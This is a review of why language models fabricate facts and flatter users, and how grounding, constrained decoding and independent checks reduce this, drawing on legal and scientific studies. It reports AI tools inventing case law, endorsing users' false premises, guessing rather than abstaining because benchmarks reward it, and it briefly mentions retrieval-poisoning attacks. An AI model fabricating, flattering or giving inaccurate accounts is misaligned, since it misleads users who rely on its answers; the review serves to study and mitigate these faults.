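# Reducing fabrication and sycophancy in language models through system design: grounding, constrained output and independent checks

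## How language models fabricate and why they agree with users

A large language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Chatbots, search assistants and legal research tools run on such models. Even recent models sometimes present invented or unsupported material as fact, which researchers call hallucination, and sometimes endorse what a user says when the evidence is against it, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers can try to reduce both faults by changing how they train the model. They can also design the system around the model so that an unfounded or merely agreeable answer is less likely to arise or to reach the reader. How much system design can help depends on what causes the faults.

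### Where the words come from

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The Bank of Canada is expected to" and needs a verb before "interest rates". If the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, sampling yields "cut" about three times in ten. The sentence reads as smoothly with "cut" as with the other two verbs, and the system doesn't check what the bank is expected to do before picking one. Always picking the most probable token would remove the variation, but a model can also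 put most of its probability on a wrong answer.

Parametric knowledge and context both shape the probabilities. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. The context is all the text the model receives when it answers: instructions, conversation and any documents the system has looked up. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare the two to closed-book and open-book exams. A model asked for the year of an obscure court decision, with no documents at hand, works from its weights. These may hold almost nothing about the case, but the model can still produce a realistic-sounding year.

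In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular one cannot tell it from the 364 wrong dates. The paper derives a lower bound on how often a model generates errors. This rate is at least about twice the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, less some correction terms that are usually small. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, for example, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training. The same reasoning probably applies to the names and citations of little-known court decisions.

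Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Researchers disagree about whether better training and grading could eliminate hallucination.

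### Truth and groundedness

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Kalai and colleagues mean plausible falsehoods, and note that others mean text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a true statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. The definition affects what is needed to check an answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that checking whether an answer is true requires some outside authority, while checking whether it is supported requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. Both checks matter for system design, so a useful definition of hallucination is model output presented as fact that is false or has no support in the sources the model received.

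Examples from Magesh and colleagues show the difference between a false statement and one that its cited document does not support. "There is no right to same-sex marriage in the United States" is false regardless of which documents the model has seen. A research tool from Westlaw, the legal database, attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules a paragraph stating that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court loses its power to hear a late filing. The rules contain no such paragraph, so they do not support the statement, which is probably also wrong about the law. If a model cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning, for the statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, the statement is true but the cited document does not support it.

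An answer can also be false even when it follows its source. Lexis+ AI, a rival tool, answered a question about abortion law by relying on a real decision that had not been overturned. But that decision described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. In computer science, groundedness normally means the degree to which an answer's sources support its claims, so this answer counts as grounded. Magesh and colleagues use the word more strictly, and require that the source be the law that governs the question. The looser sense is more useful for diagnosis because it distinguishes between a model that departs from its documents and a search that found the wrong ones.

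Vendors have sometimes defined hallucination more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues found this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. They point out that a tool that attached *Brown v. Board of Education* to every answer would also meet that standard.

Fabrication is the narrower fault of inventing a specific item, such as a court case, a quotation or a data value. It has caused the best-known embarrassments, including that of a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for citing fictional cases from ChatGPT in a brief. It is also easier to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists, whereas finding out that a real case does not support a claim requires reading it.

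### Agreement beyond the evidence

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating a user more than the evidence warrants. Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

Sycophancy is fairly easy to identify when a user asserts something false and the model gives in. It is much harder to identify when a user describes a quarrel with a friend and wants to hear that they behaved well. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for such cases, looks for replies that reassure without criticism, affirm that the user is in the right, or accept the user's framing of the story. No document settles who was right in the quarrel, so checking answers against sources is little help. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, objects that *ELEPHANT* treats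 warmth as a sign of sycophancy, although a reply can sympathise with someone's distress and still tell them they were wrong. The *FIGS* researchers wrote deliberately cold replies, which passed *ELEPHANT*'s scorers, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user an appropriate amount of validation.

Sycophancy can also occur without any false statement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a rule about triples of numbers with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three numbers are even. If a participant suspected "increases by 2", one version of the chatbot gave examples such as 8-10-12, which fit both the suspicion and the real rule. Only 8.4% of participants in that group found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even triples. Every example was meant to fit the real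 rule, but participants did worse when the examples were selected to match their suspicions, because this gave them confirmation that carried no information.

Many researchers trace sycophancy to training on human approval. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. If people tend to prefer answers that side with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in an idealised version of this training, agreement with users' false beliefs rises exactly when it is positively correlated with a suitably weighted measure of reward among the answers the model would already give. With light training, agreement rises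 if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. They then took prompts that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Selecting the best-scoring answer from ever larger samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

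So approval training can strengthen sycophancy, but it may not be the main source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and responses, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Tülu 3's score on *ELEPHANT*, for instance, rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during instruction tuning, then fell slightly to 73.7% after preference training. These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers used methods that skip the separate reward model, so large commercial systems could differ.

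People's preference for agreement is also weaker than usually assumed. In three collections of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The size of the preference depended heavily on who was judging. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and slightly negative among recruited annotators in five countries.

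In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) look for the cause of sycophancy in how models use their context. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models often followed the claim when it came from the user, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model is seeking the user's approval. On this account, factual sycophancy means giving a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence. This is encouraging for designers, who control what enters the context, but a model that resists its users may also resist good documents. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time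 and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%, and some of those suggestions were correct.

### When the user supplies a false premise

Fabrication and sycophancy combine when a user asserts something false and the model invents support for it, a tendency that *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) named contra-factual bias. Magesh and colleagues asked Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when in fact she had joined the majority. The tool did not correct the mistake and added further false information about the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) contrasts a typical bad answer to the same question, that she thought marriage policy belonged to the states, with a good one, which begins "The premise is wrong." Answering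 the question as posed means giving a reason for her dissent, and any such reason is a hallucination because she did not dissent.

Chatbots can still accept a false premise when they have access to search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked commercial chatbots with web search switched on about the day's news. Models that answered 88 to 96% of well-formed questions correctly answered only 19 to 70% correctly when a question contained a subtly altered fact. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise and built an answer on it 64% of the time.

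*BrokenMath* (2025), a test in which users ask for proofs of false theorems, examined whether models simply share the user's mistake. It asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite, true statements, and the model attempted to do so in 97.7% of cases. The request therefore largely determined which side the model argued. The model may have been agreeing with the user or just following instructions, and the experiment does not separate the two, but a user with a false theorem receives a bogus proof in either case.

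In legal consultations, sycophancy can occur with or without fabrication. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, had models interview simulated clients, whose stories came from real court cases, and then write a legal memo. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 was sycophantic without fabricating. The interview supported every claim in its memo, but the model adopted the client's theory of underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy provided for the bonus, and it resolved none of the legal issues on the experts' list. Kimi-K2.6 showed both faults in another case, where the client was evasive and the model filled the gaps with assumptions that strengthened the client's claim.

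The following discussion uses a request from the study by Magesh and colleagues as a test case. A user believes that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels, and asks for court decisions that support this rule. No such rule exists. If the model proceeds as though it did, the next tokens have to form a case citation, with the names of two parties, a volume number, a court and a year. The training data contained many citations in that format but none that supports the rule, so the model may well invent a decision. If it has a search engine, it may instead find a real decision about theft and describe it as though it concerned sunlight. A good answer tells the user that the rule appears to be mistaken and cites authority to the contrary. Magesh and colleagues also accept a refusal that reports finding no relevant sources.

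### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can change what the model sees, what it can output, and what happens to the output before anyone reads it. To change what the model sees, the system can search a database of real decisions and add the relevant passages to the model's context. It can also rewrite that request as a neutral question, such as whether blocking sunlight from solar panels counts as theft, so that the model doesn't see what the user believes.

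The system could restrict the model's output by accepting only citations to decisions that the search returned, or the entry "no supporting decision found". The model then cannot enter an invented case name in the citation field. After the model answers, an ordinary program can look up each case and compare each quotation with the original text, and a second model can judge whether the decision supports the claim.

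These measures catch different errors. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real decision by a different judge, with a valid citation, and presented it as Wilgarten's. A program that only checked whether the case existed would not have caught this error.

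## What makes a safeguard structural, and whether training could replace it

A structural safeguard is a part of the system that limits what the model can see, output or pass on, regardless of its training or instructions. Its structural guarantees are those that would still hold if the model were replaced with one that fabricates and flatters whenever it can. Any other protection it provides depends on the model behaving well.

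### Applying the test

A system prompt is a standing instruction from the developer, such as "use only the sources". It fails the test because a model can ignore it, though how often that happens varies. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 100 questions with no supporting documents, telling them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38.

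Training a model to cite its sources fails too. It may make the model cite more consistently than an instruction does, but the worst-case model would not cite reliably, and nothing outside the model would make up for that.

A decoder, the program that turns the model's probabilities into text, can pass the test by blocking every token that would lead outside a list of permitted values. If the list contains only the decisions that a search returned, even the worst-case model cannot put an invented case in the citation field. It can still choose the wrong case, and could answer a question about stealing sunlight with a real decision about stolen copper. Removing the user's opinion from the question also passes, because the model then has no stated opinion to agree with.

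A filter that deletes unsupported sentences is harder to classify. The model cannot prevent the deletion, but what the filter guarantees depends on how it measures support. A filter that deletes every quotation differing from the source by even one character lets no altered quotation through. If it only counts the words a sentence shares with the source, a false sentence built from the source's words will get through.

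A check by a second language model is only partly structural. The answering model cannot skip it, but the verdict comes from another trained model, which can make its own mistakes.

Safeguards are therefore structural to different degrees, and each guarantees one stated property, which is seldom truth. Hintsanen also tested a gate that blocks answers with low scores. The score averages three measurements: how far three attempts agree, how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and what share of the answer's content words appear in the documents. On ten questions, two sources contradicted each other and the right response was to abstain. The gate let through seven answers from GPT-4o and seven from GPT-4o-mini, because the models had picked one source's answer and repeated it consistently, in words that appeared in the documents. The gate guaranteed that every answer it let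 through scored above the threshold, but not that the evidence settled the question.

### The argument for structure

A language model gives some probability to almost any text, including fabrications. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that such a model hallucinates with some probability, though it may be tiny. Training and instructions shift the probabilities but do not normally bring them to zero, and developers can measure the result only on the questions they test. An ordinary program can check some properties exactly, such as whether a case is in a database, and block any output that fails. A structural safeguard of this kind can therefore guarantee those properties, which training cannot do.

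This seems right, but it establishes little. Knowing that a case exists is of limited use to a lawyer if the case does not support the claim. If training made invented cases rarer than mistakes in the database, few people would need the guarantee. The argument for structural safeguards would be much stronger if training could not reduce hallucination below some minimum rate, and several theorems appear to show that it cannot.

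### What the impossibility theorems assume

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, in the theorem's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text about that often.

Some facts follow no pattern, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Any new batch of real text will contain some lunches that were not in the training data, and the share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the share that will be new. A calibrated model must put about that much probability on lunches it has never seen. Because false statements about lunches vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. The earlier estimate for birthdays rests on the same reasoning.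 More exactly, the hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear once, minus the model's miscalibration, minus two terms that are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the training set is large.

The theorem assumes error-free training data, at most one such fact per document, and a model that generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know".

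A model that abstains whenever it has not learned the answer escapes the bound, because it states new facts less often than real text does and so is no longer calibrated. Pretraining tends to correct this imbalance, since a model that gave its likelier statements too much probability overall would predict better if they were scaled down. Later training does not necessarily correct it, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a structural design that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

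Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to most publications, because these appear many times in the training data, although limited capacity could still cause it to do so. They also see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a system that can detect such errors can filter them out.

Other theorems come from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any departure from a function that gives the one correct output for every input. Their proof lists all the models in a given class and all possible questions. It then sets the correct answer to the first question to something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question to something other than the second model's,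 and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. A variant makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

In their proof, Xu and colleagues define the correct answers so that each model gets some wrong. This shows that no model is right in every possible world, but gives no estimate of how often a model errs in ours. They acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but point out that any model that answers an unseen question will be wrong in some possible world. They also say that their general theorem does not apply to models with access to external knowledge, such as a database.

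*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) bases a proof about language models on a question that always has a definite answer, whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. But the paper's proof allows only the answers "halts" and "doesn't halt", so it does not cover a model that may abstain.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out which limits remain when a system may abstain. A system can avoid every error by abstaining on everything, so the limit is on coverage, the share of questions it answers. For example, in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, no program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic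 with addition alone.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. According to the paper, a system must hallucinate infinitely often on some kinds of problem if it always answers and, whenever it gets a question right, also gets every paraphrase of it right. Only a system that can in effect say "I don't know" avoids this.

A model can also make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. For example, if it failed only on questions longer than a million words, hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, given some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of language, so it may require far more data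 than is practical. Still, none of these theorems rules out a trained model that rarely hallucinates and abstains when it should.

### The case for better incentives

On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues reply to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." They argue that models still guess after training because the usual tests reward guessing over abstaining. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

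This would explain why separate hallucination tests have not solved the problem. If two models know the same things, but one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher on most leaderboards, even if it does worse on a specialist hallucination test. Adding search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

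Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored and stating the new rule in each question. A model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a nine-point penalty for an error. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores −1 on average, so the model should abstain, while one with a 95% chance scores +0.5 on average, so the model should answer. In general, for a threshold *t*, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*.

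Unlike external checks, the proposal could improve answers on any subject, including those for which nobody has built a database. It also seems feasible, because earlier research found that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answers are accurate. There is also some direct evidence that incentives work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and gave models credit for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

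It is less clear how much of the problem incentives explain. A model may fabricate a citation because training rewarded guessing, or because it cannot retrieve the right one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model should be about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs.

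The argument about incentives does not count against structural safeguards either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, lists retrieval and tool use among the effective remedies, while noting that the problem persists.

### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal published that December, argue that incentives cannot fix the underlying problem. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, must always produce a next token. It learns statistical relations between tokens, which they say do not represent facts about the world, so it cannot distinguish a gap in its knowledge from a weak pattern and fills the gap with something plausible. In their view, rewards can change how often this happens,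 but only an external system can establish whether a claim is true and force the model to abstain.

The weak point is the step from "must produce a token" to "cannot abstain", because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that abstention is only another learned pattern, triggered by contexts that resemble earlier abstentions. But users only need that pattern to appear at the right times. Whether the model "knows" that it is ignorant matters less than how well its abstentions track its errors, which is an empirical question.

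Ackermann and Emanuilov rely on work they had reported a month earlier in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). For that paper, they built 17,726 question-and-answer pairs about US rivers and a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts in the form "Colorado River, length, 2,334 km". The system retrieves part of the graph, the model writes an answer, and a program breaks the answer into claims in the same form. The "Licensing Oracle" then checks that each claim is in the graph and breaks none of seven rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any claim fails, the user sees "I don't know".

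| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma after training on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma after training to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini with ordinary retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

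The Oracle gave no false answers to questions that the graph could not support, and all its abstentions counted as appropriate. Only 56.7% of abstentions by the Gemma model trained to abstain counted as appropriate. The Oracle's results were nearly identical on a second test of 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which.

These perfect scores follow almost by definition, because the Oracle abstains when a claim is missing from the graph, and the paper counts an abstention as appropriate when the graph does not support the claim. About 15% of the graph's attributes came from a language model, so a claim could match the graph and still be false. The evaluation also assumes that the program extracts every claim correctly. The Oracle rejected only half of the claims that broke the rules, and according to the paper's conclusion, it sometimes abstained when it should have answered.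 Accuracy was no better than with ordinary retrieval, which suggests that access to the facts produced most of the gain over the models alone.

The experiment is even weaker as a test of the incentive theory. The researchers ran each system once, and the number of questions ranged from 4,208 to 23,781. They further trained only one model, a small one, and training it on the facts halved its accuracy, which may reflect that training run more than training in general. To teach abstention, they replaced wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know". They never tried the remedy they set out to refute, a reward that penalises errors more than abstentions. The Oracle shows that an external check can keep unsupported claims out of answers when a reliable database covers the subject, but not that such a check is necessary.

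### Whether structure and training need each other

Hintsanen combined the gate with an instruction to abstain. Following instructions is a trained ability, so this also partly tests training. On 50 questions, the instruction alone eliminated hallucination in GPT-4o but made it abstain on one of ten answerable questions. The gate alone caused no mistaken abstentions, but 18% of responses were hallucinations. Together they did no better than the instruction alone. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the combination cut hallucination from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question.

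The gate helped far more on the 100 questions without documents, where it blocked all 38 answers that GPT-3.5-turbo gave despite the instruction. But a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly on that test. The results suggest that a gate is useful when a model ignores its instructions, but they don't show whether it adds much when a model follows them.

There are still reasons to expect training and structural safeguards to work best together. If 20% of a model's claims are unsupported and a check misses a tenth of those, 2% of the model's claims will be unsupported and still reach the reader. Training that halves the 20% also halves the 2%, provided the check still misses only a tenth. The check could miss a larger share, though, because training might mainly remove the obvious errors that it would have caught anyway. Training also affects how useful the system is,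 since a check will block most answers from a model that constantly guesses.

If the intermediate view is right, a system that combines a model trained to abstain with an external check should let through fewer unsupported claims than either the trained model alone or the same check applied to a model that guesses, provided all three answer the same share of questions. This prediction would fail if checks caught almost nothing in the output of well-trained models, or if a good check worked equally well with any model.

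## Answering from retrieved sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. The model can then base its answer on documents that readers can check, rather than only on what it learned in training. Many AI search engines and legal research tools work this way. RAG is only partly a structural safeguard, because the system controls which passages the model sees, but ordinary RAG does not force the answer to follow from them.

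### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits each document into short passages and indexes them. The passages are short because the few relevant lines would be hard to find in a whole judgment. A word index records which passages contain each word, and passages that share rare words with the question rank higher. This works well for exact names and section numbers, but it can miss a passage about "larceny" when the user wrote "theft". A vector index is better at matching different words with similar meanings. A neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Many systems use both indexes and merge the results.

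When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and finds the passages with the closest vectors. A slower model may then reorder the best candidates by reading each one alongside the question. The system pastes the top few into the context, usually with an instruction to rely on them, and the language model generates an answer token by token, as it would without them.

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and paired a vector index with BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. Since the system cannot be sure which passage is the right one, it averages over several:

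*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer, *z* is a passage, and the sum runs over the top-ranked passages. The first factor is the passage's weight, which is larger the more closely the passage's vector matches the question's. The second is the probability that the model writes the answer after reading that passage. Suppose two passages have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second. The answer's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. In a second version of the method, the system takes this average separately for each token, so one sentence can draw on several passages.

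RAG answered 44.5% of a set of real search queries correctly, while the best model without retrieval, though far larger, answered 36.6% correctly. People also compared pairs of quiz questions, one written by RAG and one by BART alone. They judged RAG's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%.

Current systems rarely compute this sum. They usually put all the retrieved passages into one context, and the model processes them together. The ranking still determines which passages are included, but no explicit weight controls how much each one affects the answer.

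Many systems also let the model run the search as an agent, which writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, tested 33 models this way on 500 cases from Thai courts, with a tool that returned ten sections of law per search. Among the models that used the tool, the average number of searches per case ranged from 1.2 to 45.5 and was unrelated to how well the model did. Access to the tool improved the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six, most of which rarely or never used it. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, rose only from 7.40 to 7.78 out of 10, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had much less knowledge of Thai law, gained 2.60 points.

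### What verification covers

A source is verified when an identifiable person or organisation, other than the model, has confirmed who issued it, that the stored text is accurate, and that the document was valid on the relevant date. A verified judgment or paper can still be wrong or badly reasoned.

In a curated collection, such as a publisher's database of court decisions, the operator selects each document and can vouch for all of these properties. The operator usually can't promise that the collection is complete, so a case missing from it may still exist.

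Approving whole sites gives less assurance than approving individual documents, because the operator relies on the publisher to vet each page. A court's website may include a party's argument alongside the judgment that rejected it, and a journal's website may still include a paper that the journal has withdrawn.

A search engine ranks pages on the open web by relevance and signs of quality, but doesn't verify their claims. Some people may also plant false text for RAG systems to find. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites research on such attacks, including one called PoisonedRAG.

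Verification has to include the date, because a genuine, official text can be the wrong version for the case. In an example from Akarajaradwong and colleagues, Thailand's Supreme Court considered in 2014 whether a woman could receive her dead sister's old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. She could not, because the law in force did not list siblings among the eligible heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings. A model given the current text got the case wrong, and the same model got it right with the earlier text.

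A system that retrieves the current version of a law can give wrong answers about cases decided under an earlier one. Of 156,650 Thai legal decisions checked in one study, 50.7% cite law that has since changed. The study also tested 13 open models, which received the correct sections for each case in either the current version or the version in force at the time. Using the current version lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points out of 10 where the law had changed, and by 0.79 where the law no longer existed. Amendments that changed only the wording did not lower scores, while those that changed the relevant rule lowered them by 0.45. But the models cited nearly the same section numbers with either version, so checking only the numbers would have missed most of these errors.

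The remedy is to store every version of a law with its dates and have the system, not the model, filter by date. However the model behaves, it then cannot retrieve the wrong version, though it might still recall it from training. In the search experiments, switching from the current text to the text in force on the relevant date recovered 0.11 points for amended law and 0.47 for repealed law. The gains were limited partly because the search found the right sections only 48% of the time with the historical index and 40% with the current one.

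Most users ask about current law, so the danger for them is an outdated version left in the collection. The same filter handles this for statutes, but case law is harder. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thomson*, a report on models developed by Thomson Reuters, that some very old precedents still bind courts while later rulings have superseded others. The system therefore needs a record of how later courts treated each decision. Without it, the system can repeat the mistake described earlier, when Lexis+ AI relied on a real abortion decision that applied an overruled standard.

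Retracted papers raise the same problem in science. Journals retract papers they can no longer endorse, often because of serious errors or misconduct, but copies of the original text remain in circulation. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, with no access to the web. In 82 to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted.

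Tools with search can still mishandle retracted papers. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to its article, which beSpacific reposted, Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling eight correctly, while three products marketed for scientific use handled none entirely correctly.

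A program could look up each paper in a database of retractions before the model sees it. That check has to cover files that users upload as well as search results. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, found that some tools flagged a retraction, but identified uploaded PDFs as a blind spot.

When two reliable sources conflict, both may pass verification. If the system then leaves the choice to the model, irrelevant features can decide it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events, with each table attributed to a fictional source. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media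 user's table appeared twice, all 13 models came to favour it over the government's version. A search that returns several copies of one mistaken post could have the same effect. Most of the models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had the option. These were fairly small models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger systems may do better.

### Why retrieval influences an answer without binding it

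In the formula, the passage *z* affects the probability of each answer but does not exclude any, so the model can still give answers that appear nowhere in the passage. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, their system was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that only copied from the passages would always have been wrong. But this also means the model can add false statements.

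The model can ignore a passage and answer from its weights, or blend the two, for example by taking the parties' names from a judgment and the year from its weights. When the 2020 system wrote about Hemingway, the retrieved passages strongly influenced the first word of *The Sun Also Rises*, but their influence then faded. BART could complete the title without the passages. A model could complete a case name in the same way, even if the rest of it was not in the passage.

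A model can also misread or misapply the right passage. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave models the exact sections of law the court had used, commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72 to 92% of answers and open models in 39 to 79%.

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow a context that contradicts common knowledge. In each of the benchmark's roughly 4,900 questions, the context either lacks the answer, supports two conflicting answers or supports a false one. To create the false contexts, they took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as the claim that branches float because wood is magnetic. They instructed the tested models to use only the context.

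GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these science questions correctly with no context. With the false context, it gave the answer the context supported 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample of the questions. But the 18 models in the study all date from September 2024 or earlier, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

More recent models can follow a false context far more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, largely about films, books and similar works, and placed a sentence containing a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct answer to abandon. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also repeated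 the false answer 98.7% of the time on the one-third of questions that covered the best-known subjects.

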